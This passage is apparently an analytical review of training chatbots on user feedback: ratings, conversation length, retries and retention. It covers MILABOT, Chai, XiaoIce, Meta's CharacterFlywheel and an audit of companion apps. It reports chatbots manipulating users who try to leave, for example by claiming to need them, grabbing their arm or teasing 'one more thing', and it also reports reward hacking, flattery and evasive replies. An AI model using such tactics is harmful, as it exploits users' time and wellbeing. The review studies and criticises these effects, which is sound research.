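If the old policy chose the rabbit fact 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 20% of the time, the example counts double. Strictly, the weight should be the product of these ratios for every reply up to that point, because the new policy might have led the conversation elsewhere. But ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, and ten ratios of one half to less than 0.001, so a few conversations would far outweigh the rest. The team therefore used only the ratio for the current reply, which biases the result somewhat but makes learning much steadier.

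The reward combined the rating with the user's reactions:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user's next message is negative} \\ R/T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the final rating and $T$ the number of replies. Take the ten-reply conversation with four stars, and suppose two of the replies drew an angry comment. Those two earn nothing and the other eight earn 0.4 each, for a total of 3.2. The missing 0.8 disappears instead of going to the better replies. (The shorter account, by Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, prints a simpler update that gives every reply the full $R$.)

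Dividing by $T$ makes this reward favour short conversations. A reply in a five-reply conversation rated three stars gets a reward of 0.6, while a reply in a twenty-reply conversation rated five stars gets 0.25. The algorithm picked a conversation at random and then one reply from it, so longer conversations didn't make up the difference by appearing more often.

More oddly, the formula never gives a reply a negative reward, because ratings run from 1 to 5. If a ten-reply conversation gets one star, the lowest rating, each reply earns a reward of 0.1, and the update makes all ten more likely. An angry comment only reduces the reward to zero, which leaves the reply's probability unchanged. On this scale the update can't reverse direction, although Serban and colleagues write that a low score produces an update that is close to zero or reversed.

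The usual remedy is to subtract the average rating from each conversation's rating before dividing it among the replies. If the average is 3, each reply in the four-star conversation gets (4 − 3)/10 = 0.1 and each reply in the one-star conversation gets (1 − 3)/10 = −0.2, so training now makes the replies in the one-star conversation less likely.

With unlimited data, the subtraction would make no difference on average. The probabilities of the candidate replies must add up to one, so adding the same amount to every reward cancels out and only the differences between rewards matter. In a few thousand conversations, though, most situations occur only once, with a single recorded reply. Training without the subtraction then tends to make the old chatbot's reply more likely even when the user was unhappy, though by a smaller amount. The team limited this effect by letting REINFORCE change only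 one layer of the network.

The fourth method was the same algorithm with the reward model's predictions in place of $R/T$, still with zero after a negative message.

### Practising in a simulated conversation

The fifth method took its reward from the network trained on crowdworkers' labels instead of from ratings. The team built a simulator that reduced the state of a conversation to the type of the user's last message (ten types, such as a greeting or a personal question), its mood (three levels) and whether it was generic, which gave 60 possible states. At each step, the simulator drew a recorded conversation that matched the current state, and the policy chose a reply. The network then scored the reply from −2 (very poor) to 2 (excellent), and another model, trained on recorded exchanges, predicted the user's next state.

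The team trained the policy with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each reply as its immediate reward plus a discounted sum of later rewards. They tried discount factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Even at 0.5, a reward three replies later counts for only an eighth as much as an immediate one, so distant rewards had little effect on the policy.

There was a good reason for this caution. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *The Bottleneck Simulator*, later generalised the approach and worked out how wrong its value estimates can be. One source of error is that the simulator treats different conversations as the same state. If the true values of two such conversations can differ by up to $\varepsilon$, this adds an error of at most

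$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. That is $2\varepsilon$ for a discount of 0.5 and about $0.22\varepsilon$ for 0.1. At 0.9 it would be $18\varepsilon$, and 60 states are a very crude summary of human conversation.

### What the ratings taught MILABOT

The policy trained on users' ratings learned to choose safe replies. It strongly preferred those from Alicebot, a template program whose replies were among the most generic in the system. The Q-learning policy used Alicebot much less and chose more *Washington Post* comments, Google search results and interesting facts. In live conversations, the ratings-trained policy's replies were less specific, with an average of 1.45 noun phrases compared with 1.98 for the Q-learning policy.

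Serban and colleagues suggest that practice in the simulator let the Q-learning policy try risky replies and learn to recover when they failed. Recorded conversations contain few such recoveries, and their ratings are noisy. The reward formula may also have contributed, because a bland reply seldom makes anyone angry and so seldom earns a zero.

There is no sign that the policy learned from the ratings to provoke users, even though it had plenty of internet comments to choose from. This is weak evidence about the star ratings themselves, because the rule that gave a score of zero after a negative message would have discouraged provocation whatever the star rating.

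The first live test, from 29 July to 6 August 2017, randomly assigned users to one of six policies. One was a hand-written rule that sent an answer from Amazon's question-answering service if there was one and an Alicebot reply otherwise. Turn counts here include both sides' messages.

| Policy | Average rating | Average number of turns | Share of user messages that were negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
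| Hand-written rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 31.8 | 5.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 34.9 | 8.1% |
| Predicted ratings | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 27.8 | 6.5% |
| REINFORCE on users' ratings | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 37.5 | 6.3% |
| REINFORCE on predicted ratings | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 34.6 | 6.9% |
| Q-learning in the simulator | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 30.3 | 5.4% |

REINFORCE on users' ratings tied with the hand-written rule, which is less surprising given that the rule also relied heavily on Alicebot. The best measure of what the ratings added is a comparison with the network REINFORCE started from, which was trained on crowdworkers' labels. That network averaged 2.80 stars. After training on users' ratings, the average was 0.06 stars higher, a difference well within the margin of error.

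The live result fell short of what Serban and colleagues had estimated. Before the test, they used recorded conversations to estimate each policy's score, and REINFORCE came out well ahead of Q-learning, at 2.45 against 2.08. They had warned against trusting this estimate because REINFORCE had been trained to maximise the same quantity. Their warning was justified, and it applies to anyone who trains a chatbot on a set of ratings and then judges it with the same kind of calculation.

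REINFORCE also had the longest conversations, averaging 37.5 turns, compared with 22 for all teams in the semifinals. The reward gave no bonus for length, so any real effect on length was indirect. The team suspects some of the extra turns came from frustrated users who repeated themselves in the hope of a better answer. REINFORCE's ratings averaged 2.99 in conversations of under 10 turns, 2.56 in those of 20 to 39 turns and 3.26 in those of 40 or more, so they did not rise steadily with length. Each of these averages is based on only 30 to 70 ratings.

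### Two more tests

The team ran the two most promising policies against each other twice more:

| Test | REINFORCE on users' ratings | Q-learning in the simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 July to 6 August | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.15 ± 0.20 |
| 6 to 15 August | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 2.92 ± 0.12 |
| 15 to 21 August | 3.03 ± 0.18 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |

The second test reversed the order, and the third was close to a tie. By the third test, the length advantage had also switched to Q-learning, with 33.7 turns against 30.9.

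Serban and colleagues offer several explanations. The school year was starting, so fewer children were probably using the chatbot, and adults may be less forgiving when a risky reply goes wrong. Many users had also tried other socialbots by then and expected more. The researchers still see the third test as a sign that Q-learning is the better policy.

The figures don't show whether Q-learning or REINFORCE is better. If the true difference was the same in all three tests, averaging the results weighted by precision puts REINFORCE ahead by 0.01 stars, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Q-learning's lead in the first test was probably largely luck, because the top scorer among six similar policies usually looks better than it is. The team left the hand-written rule out of the later tests, so we can't tell whether either policy would have beaten it there.

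The opening question seems to have mattered about as much as the algorithm. One component picked at random from 40 conversation starters. With the two best policies, conversations averaged 3.17 stars when the question was about animals, food or films, and 2.91 when it was about news or politics. MILABOT had many components devoted to news and politics, so a lack of material is not an obvious explanation for the lower ratings. The team noticed from the transcripts that many users seemed to be children or teenagers, who would probably rather talk about pets. Because the component picked its questions at random, this comparison is better evidence than most comparisons between topics, although the team seems to have grouped the questions after seeing which ones did well.

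This result also shows how credit assignment can go wrong. If a question about pets raises the final rating, every later reply in that conversation also gets credit, including the bad ones. A reward model trained on such data may favour replies about pets, whatever their quality.

### Ratings against length

Alana, Heriot-Watt's entry in the same contest, also chose among replies proposed by separate components. Shalyminov and colleagues trained two versions of a neural network to rank the proposals, one on ratings and one on conversation length. They gave each reply the rating or length of its whole conversation as a training target. They reasoned that most replies in a good conversation are good, and that with enough data the best and worst would stand out.

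The first version used replies from conversations rated 4 or 5 stars as good examples and replies from those rated 1 or 2 as bad ones. The second took its good examples from long conversations and its bad ones from short ones. The team trained each version on 500,000 replies. Before training, they removed quiz games and conversations of fewer than three turns. They also removed the longest 5% of conversations, because some extremely long ones consisted of users repeating themselves.

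To test the rankers, the team found 24,982 replies that users had answered with praise, such as "that's pretty cool". Each ranker had to place the praised reply above a reply chosen at random from elsewhere in the data.

| Ranker | Share of cases with the praised reply on top |
| --- | --- |
| Hand-written formula | 47.8% |
| Simple linear model trained on length | 74.2% |
| Simple linear model trained on ratings | 77.3% |
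| Neural network trained on length | 82.4% |
| Neural network trained on ratings | 84.7% |

With the same amount of data, the ranker trained on ratings did slightly better than the one trained on conversation length. But the length-trained ranker could also learn from unrated conversations, so the team could give it more examples. With up to a million of them, it outperformed the ratings-trained ranker and reached 87%. Shalyminov and colleagues concluded that developers no longer need expensive ratings, and *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) repeats that length is a sufficient signal for training a ranker.

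That conclusion goes too far. Praise and length were correlated, which gave the version trained on length an advantage on this test. The random alternative was probably often off topic and easy to reject. The rankers could also see which component had produced each reply, so they may have learned little more than that users thank a chatbot for fun facts. The two versions scored almost the same even though ratings and length were nearly uncorrelated in Alana's data, which suggests that the test can't distinguish a chatbot that people like from one that keeps them talking. A live comparison of the two versions would have been far more informative.

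### Learning how to split the score

More recent work trains the language model itself, so a chatbot can learn to write new replies as well as choose among existing ones. Some of it also tries to learn how much each reply contributed, instead of assuming equal shares. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used 1,656 recorded video calls between people, which lasted 31 minutes on average. Afterwards the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers trained a reward model so that its scores for the individual replies would add up to that final rating, by minimising

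$$\left(R - \sum_{t} r_\theta(h_t, a_t)\right)^2$$

This does not determine how the rating is split among the replies. If a ten-reply conversation is rated 4, the error is zero whether every reply gets a reward of 0.4 or one reply gets 4 and the other nine get 0. Only comparisons across many conversations can favour one split over another. In practice, the model gave nearly the same reward to every reply.

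Lee and colleagues therefore added a second target, which was 1 if the listener's face looked positive after a remark and 0 if it did not. They then used each reward model to train Llama 2, an openly available language model, and asked 300 crowdworkers to compare the replies:

| Training of Llama 2 | Judged positive | Would talk to it again | Judged sensible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of these rewards | 26.7% | 28.0% | 80.3% |
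| Final rating only | 16.3% | 11.3% | 69.0% |
| Facial reactions only | 25.3% | 26.0% | 90.0% |
| Both | 44.3% | 41.7% | 80.7% |

Training on the final rating alone made the chatbot worse on all eight of the study's measures. Yet its reward model predicted the final ratings slightly better than the combined reward model, with an error of 172 versus 177. A developer who checks only how well a reward model predicts ratings could easily pick the wrong one.

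The study is limited because the researchers trained each version only once and the crowdworkers read replies without talking to the chatbot. The crowdworkers also said they would rather talk again to the untrained Llama 2 (28%) than to the human who had taken part in the original call (17%). They may have been judging how polished the text was more than whether the speaker was good company.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces the hand-made rule about faces with a language model. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and the final rating, and told it to split the rating into parts that added up to it, one for each of one speaker's remarks. They trained a reward model on these parts, then used it to train Llama 2. In the new comparison, 20% of crowdworkers would talk to the resulting chatbot again, against 16% for the untrained one, 2% for the one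 trained on the final rating alone and 23% for the 2024 method. Adding descriptions of the listener's face and voice raised the figure to 21%. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit from transcripts alone.

A language model's division of the score is still only an informed guess, so a chatbot trained this way learns o3-mini's guesses about what people like as well as what users liked. When one speaker asked "have you finished college?", the version without video gave the question neutral or slightly positive credit. The version with video gave it a clearly negative score, apparently because the listener looked uncomfortable. Overall, the rewards from transcripts alone were no higher for remarks that drew a positive expression than for the rest. Small changes to the instructions could also alter the division considerably.

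The researchers also tested replies to people seeking emotional support. With the transcript-only method, the share of crowdworkers who judged the replies positive rose from 17% to 35%, but the share who found them sensible fell from 92% to 83%, and the share who found them specific from 89% to 75%. This shift from substance towards warmth is unsurprising, because the final rating was based on how good the conversation felt. The same shift can be a sign of flattery.

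### Training over many turns

Other recent work trains the language model on conversations with simulated users instead of using ratings from real people. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs several conversations from the same starting point, scores each one and subtracts the group's average. If four conversations score 4, 3, 3 and 2, the replies in the first get 1, those in the middle two get 0 and those in the last get −1, before the algorithm adjusts for how widely the scores are spread. Subtracting the average solves MILABOT's problem with one-star conversations. The need for several conversations from the same starting point also explains the move to simulation, since a real user can't start the same conversation afresh four times.

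Basic GRPO still gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. *MICA* (2026), which deals with emotional support, explains why it is impractical to fix this by comparing alternative replies at each point. Every alternative leads to a different conversation, which needs alternatives of its own, so four options at each of ten replies would mean simulating 4¹⁰, or more than a million, conversations. MICA instead combines an immediate reward for each reply with the total reward that follows it.

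Researchers have tried several such compromises. *UserRL* (2025) compares equal credit with schemes such as "reward-to-go", which gives each reply the discounted sum of later rewards. An early question then gets credit for the solution it made possible. *EIBench* (2026) gives the simulated user an explicit emotional state and rewards each reply according to the change it produces in that state. It uses the final score only for evaluation.

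*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) applies a related idea to training simulated users. Suppose three turns score 5, 4 and 3, and the average for the group of conversations is 3.5. Without the adjustment for spread, subtracting the average gives the turns 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Training then makes the third turn less likely, even though the conversation is above average. The three values still average 0.5, the same value the conversation would get if it were scored as a whole. If there is only one score for the whole conversation, the method has to copy it to every turn and can't separate weaker turns from stronger ones.

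*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much finer credit helps. The researchers trained agents that use software tools on a user's behalf. One group learned only from whether the task succeeded, and the other also received credit based on the user's next message. With everything else matched, the extra credit raised average performance by 5.91 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 10.22 points for one with 14 billion. This credit is a more refined form of MILABOT's rule about negative messages. But the users were simulated, and the researchers could verify the final result. Unlike a star rating, a verifiable result limits how much an agent can gain just by pleasing the user.

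## Training for longer conversations and return visits

Companion apps avoid part of the credit-assignment problem by using a signal available for every reply, which is whether the user writes back. Chai has published the most detailed experiments on this signal. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on it and on two other signals, then measured how long people talked and how many were still using the app a month later. The version that kept people talking longest did not bring the most people back.

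### Labelling every reply

Each of the 50 million partial conversations in Chai's dataset is a real conversation cut off after one of the chatbot's replies, so a conversation with six replies produces six of them. To label a reply, the team picks a number K and checks whether the user sent at least K more messages after it. In a conversation with N replies, the user sends N − i messages after reply i, so

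$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This follows the definition in the paper's text. The paper's own formula puts one reply in both classes, apparently by mistake.

Suppose Ben plays a detective and the chatbot plays an innkeeper. With K = 2, the labels are:

| Reply | What the innkeeper does | Ben's later messages | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
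| 1 | Describes the inn and the body upstairs | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Mocks Ben's hat | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Describes the inn again, word for word | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Lets slip that the cook has a key | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Confesses to the murder | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Wishes him good night | 0 | 0 |

The rule marks the last K replies of every conversation as bad and all earlier ones as good, whatever they contain. It therefore counts the confession as a failure, although Ben was playing to get it, and the repeated description as a success, even if he complained about it in his next message.

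With millions of examples, some of these errors cancel out, because replies that drive people away appear near the end of conversations more often than average. But replies that finish a story or settle a question also appear there more often, and more data does not remove that error. A reward model trained on these labels may well learn to prefer replies that leave something open.

### From labels to live tests

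The chatbot in these experiments was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The team had trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversational data made it bland. The basic reward model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It scored four candidate replies using the last 256 tokens of the conversation (roughly 200 words), and the user saw the highest-scoring reply. In most tests, the team randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the reward model and recorded their conversations for at least 12 hours.

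Conversations became up to 70% longer. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times as large added only 5. K = 2 worked better than K = 1, but raising it to 4 or 8 did not help further. The reward model also lengthened conversations with Pygmalion, a differently trained version of GPT-J, so what it had learned was not specific to one chatbot.

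Conversation length also depends on how quickly replies arrive. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A developer who compares conversation lengths between a slow chatbot and a fast one is therefore partly measuring reply speed.

The average also leaves out the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few huge conversations can dominate such an average, and collecting more data doesn't stabilize it, so the team counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is statistically reasonable, but it excludes the people most likely to be using the app too much. If a new reward model turned a 90-message conversation into a 900-message one, that conversation would drop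 out of the average.

### Longer conversations and more return visits

Chai's users can press a button to replace a reply they don't like. This "retry" gave the team its second label, which is 1 if the user kept the reply and 0 if they asked for another. In a 30-day test, the team gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with no reward model or with one of three reward models. The changes below are relative to the group with none:

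| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user will continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| The user will not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

Predicting continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, 12.1%. Predicting retries hardly changed conversation length but increased retention by 24.7%. The difference between these gains is about twice the combined margin of error, so it is probably real. The combined target increased retention slightly more than retries alone, but that difference is smaller than the margin and could be due to chance.

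Irvine and colleagues do not explain the difference. A retry is a clear sign of dissatisfaction, whereas people continue a conversation for all sorts of reasons, including to argue. If that explained the difference, the reward model trained on retries should have reduced them the most, but it reduced them slightly less than the one trained on continuation. Perhaps the two models prevented different retries, and some bad replies are more likely than others to make people give up on an app.

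The result matters because developers often use conversation length as a substitute for retention. On its engineering blog, Chai calls 30-day retention its "north star" and describes length as an approximation to it, since a retention test takes a month and exposes users to a possibly bad chatbot throughout. The team usually ran a retention test only if a reward model had beaten the previous best on length. The reward model trained on retries, which did so well on retention, had not met that condition. The team tested it anyway because it suspected that retries might affect retention separately from length.

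The retention percentages in the table are relative, so if 10% of users would normally be active on day 30, a 30% improvement means 13%. A user counts as active after sending one message that day, so someone who drops in for five minutes counts the same as someone who has talked to the chatbot until three every morning for a month. Retention corrects for one fault of conversation length, which is that irritated people may keep typing, but it doesn't distinguish people who enjoy the app from people who struggle to stop using it.

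### Stars on single replies

The team's third label came from the stars that users give to single replies. They were heavily skewed: 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum, 10.8% were three, 3.1% were two and 1.6% were one. The team trained three reward models on them, each with a different cut-off for success:

| Rating that counted as a success | Change in conversation length |
| --- | --- |
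| Two stars or more | +8.70% ± 2.54 |
| Three stars or more | +9.81% ± 2.57 |
| Four stars | +1.24% ± 2.47 |

Predicting the top rating had no measurable effect on conversation length. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding one- and two-star replies matters more than seeking out four-star ones. This is plausible, because users seem to have usually given four stars to any acceptable reply, so the difference between three and four may depend more on the user than on the reply.

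However, the team judged these reward models only by conversation length. In its own 30-day test, a reward model had barely affected length but substantially increased retention, so one trained on star ratings might have done the same. The result is therefore weak evidence that ratings are useless for training.

Ratings are also much scarcer than the other signals. When Chai was serving 70 million replies a day, users retried about 20% of them, rewrote 3% and rated 1%, according to Chai's blog. That is about 14 million retries and 700,000 star ratings a day. Since the app asked for ratings on about 5% of replies, users seem to have answered roughly one request in five.

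Irvine and colleagues did not examine what the preferred replies said, which is the biggest gap in these experiments. The reward models might have given higher scores to replies with better stories, more flattery, more sexual content or more cliffhangers, and any of these could produce the same figures. The team released its data and models, so other researchers could find out by scoring a few thousand pairs of replies.

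### Turns per session

Microsoft had set a similar target years earlier for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that it launched in China in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe optimising it for conversation-turns per session, which averaged 23. They measured this over typically one to six months, because it is easy to inflate in the short term. A chatbot that keeps writing "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can drag out a conversation, but few people will want another one. Useful skills, such as quickly booking a concert ticket, shorten the session, but Zhou and colleagues expect them to strengthen the user's bond with the chatbot.

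A long measuring period helps less than it seems to, because a dissatisfied user who quits after a week adds no more sessions, and the average increasingly describes the people who stayed. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the number of active users, which would reveal these departures.

In the paper's first sample conversation, a user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it replies that he will know after chatting with it more. This is a clear teaser, although it may have come from imitating human conversations rather than from the target. An earlier paper, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), reports that the longest session in China ran to 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, or about one turn every 15 seconds, and offers long sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value to users. Several people may have shared the account, but if it was one person, the session looks more like a reason for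 concern about their wellbeing than evidence of value.

Session length and return visits also diverged among users of Zo, another Microsoft chatbot. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the people with the most sessions had shorter ones than average, and the people with the longest sessions had fewer. Users looking for companionship came back most often, but those who wanted sexual conversation or were trying to provoke Zo had longer sessions. This doesn't prove that long sessions put people off, because free time is limited. But a model trained on session length would learn from a different group of users than one trained on return visits.

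### What goes with returning to a role-play app

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, examined what the replies contained. Working with a role-play platform that was A/B testing many chatbots, they collected 53 pairs in which one chatbot clearly retained more users than the other. They compared 1,000 conversations from each chatbot on nine features, using GPT-4 to judge the harder features.

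| Went with higher retention | No significant link |
| --- | --- |
| Longer replies | Varied vocabulary |
| Descriptions of actions and surroundings | Empathy |
| Similar replies in a row | Taking the initiative |
| Expressing feelings and opinions | Consistency with the character's biography |
| Consistency with the character's personality | |

Reply length had the strongest link to retention. Repetition was also linked to retention, which is surprising because Chirpy Cardinal's users had little patience with it. Zhang and colleagues found that the chatbots mostly repeated descriptions of the scene while the spoken lines changed, and suggest that this helps keep the story coherent. Chatbots that took the initiative more, which included asking users about their preferences and steering the conversation, did not retain more people, even though such questions should draw a response.

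These results show little sign of flattery, at least if empathy is the nearest measure of it. But the study can't establish causes, as its authors acknowledge. The chatbots in a pair often differed in their underlying language model, so longer replies may simply have come from better models. Some pairs may also have been included by chance. A pair was included if one chatbot won on at least six of seven days. If two chatbots were equally good and each day's winner were random, one of them would still win that often 12.5% of the time. Including such pairs would make real effects harder to detect, so the lack of a link with empathy is less certain than the link with length.

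### What companies have disclosed since

The fullest recent account of training for engagement is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, which runs user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper states that the aim was to increase engagement, measured as "breadth" and "depth". Breadth is roughly the share of days in a week on which people use the characters, and depth is the average amount of use among those who use them at all. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

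The depth metric counts only people who use the characters, so it would rise if occasional users stopped, even if the remaining users didn't use them more.

Meta, like Chai, trained a model to predict whether the user would write again, in this case within ten minutes. It used these predictions only to help select good replies as training examples. It did not use them as a reward in reinforcement learning, as Chai did, because predictions of users' behaviour proved too vulnerable to reward hacking. Its main reward came from annotators' comparisons of how engaging replies were.

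That reward could also rise without a matching gain in live tests. Meta's reward model rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth was 2.9% lower. Version 12 also used far more emojis. This is over-optimisation in Lambert's sense, and it led Meta to treat rates above 65% as a warning. Over all 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the measure doesn't separate deserved encouragement from flattery.

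Chai says on its website it trains language models "optimized for entertainment", a phrase that could cover longer conversations, more return visits or both.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Prolongation is hard to study mid-conversation, because no one knows when the user would otherwise have left. A goodbye shows when the user meant to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11% and 23% of conversations in three datasets included a farewell, and the share rose above half among the longest conversations. The people who use these apps most are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

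The researchers then tested six apps 200 times each. Each time, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. Two people coded whether each reply tried to manipulate the user into staying.

| App | Manipulative responses to a farewell |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
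| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31% over all 1,200 farewells.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative responses, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and pretending to physically hold the user back. In a few responses, the agent ignored the goodbye.

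### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested these tactics in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie gave one of six responses, and participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's response to the farewell | Further messages | Further time |
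| --- | --- | --- |
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says she exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Protests that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complains that she didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Says she wants to tell them one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

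All five tactics increased activity after the goodbye. The researchers report up to 14 times more engagement, but that figure applies only to the number of messages sent after the "one more thing" response. Time rose about sixfold from a very low starting point, so the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half. Participants were also leaving because the researchers told them to, and people with their own reasons to leave might respond differently.

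Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" tactic. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Anger was linked to more messages and words under all five tactics, but not to more time, which would fit people objecting quickly and then leaving. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the user repeated that they were going. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many others were polite, even when the chatbot had just written that it was grabbing their arm.

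A second experiment compared the "one more thing" response with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The response worked equally well after both, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship. Participants who received it were more curious than those who received the neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than the others did.

These results show that a continuation label would reward responses that delay a user's departure. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after a plain goodbye, so Chai's rule with K = 2 would almost always label that goodbye 0. The "one more thing" response would often get a 1, and so would any other tactic that made the user say twice more that they were leaving. Training on hearts pushed Meta's chatbot towards the opposite fault, the repetitive affectionate sign-offs that Han and colleagues describe.

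Testing for retention may correct this only in part, because people say they would be more likely to stop using an app after some of these tactics but not others. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the responses and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The neutral response scored 46. Physical restraint raised this to 74, claims of neediness to 70 and demands for an answer to 60. Protesting that the user was leaving too soon had no significant effect, nor did "one more thing", which scored 43. If people act as they say they would, a developer who tests for retention will remove the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one.

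### Training, prompts or fiction

De Freitas and colleagues conclude from their audit that some companies actively exploit the moment of farewell. The audit can't show this, because it recorded what the chatbots wrote but not why they wrote it.

Training on engagement is one possible cause, since a continuation label favours these responses. But of the five apps that used such tactics, Chai used them least, even though it is the one best known to have trained on continuation. This counts against the idea that training for long conversations is enough to explain the differences between apps. It doesn't rule out the training method as a cause, because Chai's chatbots may have changed a great deal since 2023.

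A chatbot's instructions could have the same effect. Users write many of the characters on these apps, and a character described as a jealous girlfriend will probably object when the user leaves, no matter how the company trained the language model. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so the high rates on PolyBuzz and Talkie may partly reflect their users' taste in characters.

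A chatbot may also be imitating fiction. Characters in romance and drama often grab someone's arm at the door, and language models are trained on a lot of both genres. Training can then strengthen a habit without rewarding it. Meta's team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, yet the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Dramatic farewells could spread in the same way.

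Comparing Flourish with the other apps doesn't identify the cause either, because Flourish differs from them in purpose and probably in instructions and training too. Its rate of zero shows only that a companion chatbot can respond to a goodbye without trying to keep the user talking. To find the cause, a company could compare versions of one chatbot from before and after engagement training, giving both the same characters and the same goodbyes. Repeating the test without characters would show how much the character instructions contribute.

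### Testing for replies that try to keep the user

Several benchmarks cover this kind of behaviour, though none closely matches the farewell audit. *DarkBench* (2025) tests language models for "dark patterns", or design tricks that work against the user, including a category for user retention. Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, showed the retention pattern in 97% of conversations, the highest rate among 14 models. The average over all categories was 48%, and sycophancy appeared in 13% of cases. Llama 3 70B is a general-purpose model, not a companion app, so its score is another reason to doubt that engagement training is the only cause. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

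*INTIMA* (2025) uses 368 prompts designed to bring out companion-like behaviour, based on Reddit users' accounts of their relationships with chatbots. *CompanionBench* (2026) holds whole conversations, in Chinese and English, and tries to score the substance of a reply separately from its warmth, including whether the chatbot challenges the user when it should instead of agreeing. That helps detect flattery, but a chatbot that gives honest and thoughtful advice could still beg the user not to end the conversation.

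To find out whether training makes an agent prolong conversations, a developer would learn more from repeating the farewell audit on each new version. The audit needs a language model to play the user, a list of goodbyes and two people to code the responses. With 200 farewells per version, the developer could usually detect a rise in manipulative responses from 10% to 20%. The developer should also vary the characters and include long conversations, since the goodbyes in the published audit came after only four exchanges and the heaviest users talk for far longer.

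## Whether these signals reward provocation

Chai's team found that training on continued conversation keeps people talking, but did not examine the replies that had this effect. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained versions of one chatbot on different features of the user's next message, then counted the controversial and unfriendly replies from each. Their experiment is the main evidence that training on engagement signals can make a chatbot provoke people.

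### Six ways to label a reply

The data came from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Pang and colleagues used 3.1 million of its messages from the first six months. They labelled each message a success or a failure according to what the user did next, and tried six definitions of success. The loosest required only that the user reply. Two others required a minimum length, one of 5 words and the other of 20. The remaining three required at least 5 words and a certain tone, which existing language classifiers judged. One of these required a tone that was not negative, one a positive tone, and one a joyful tone.

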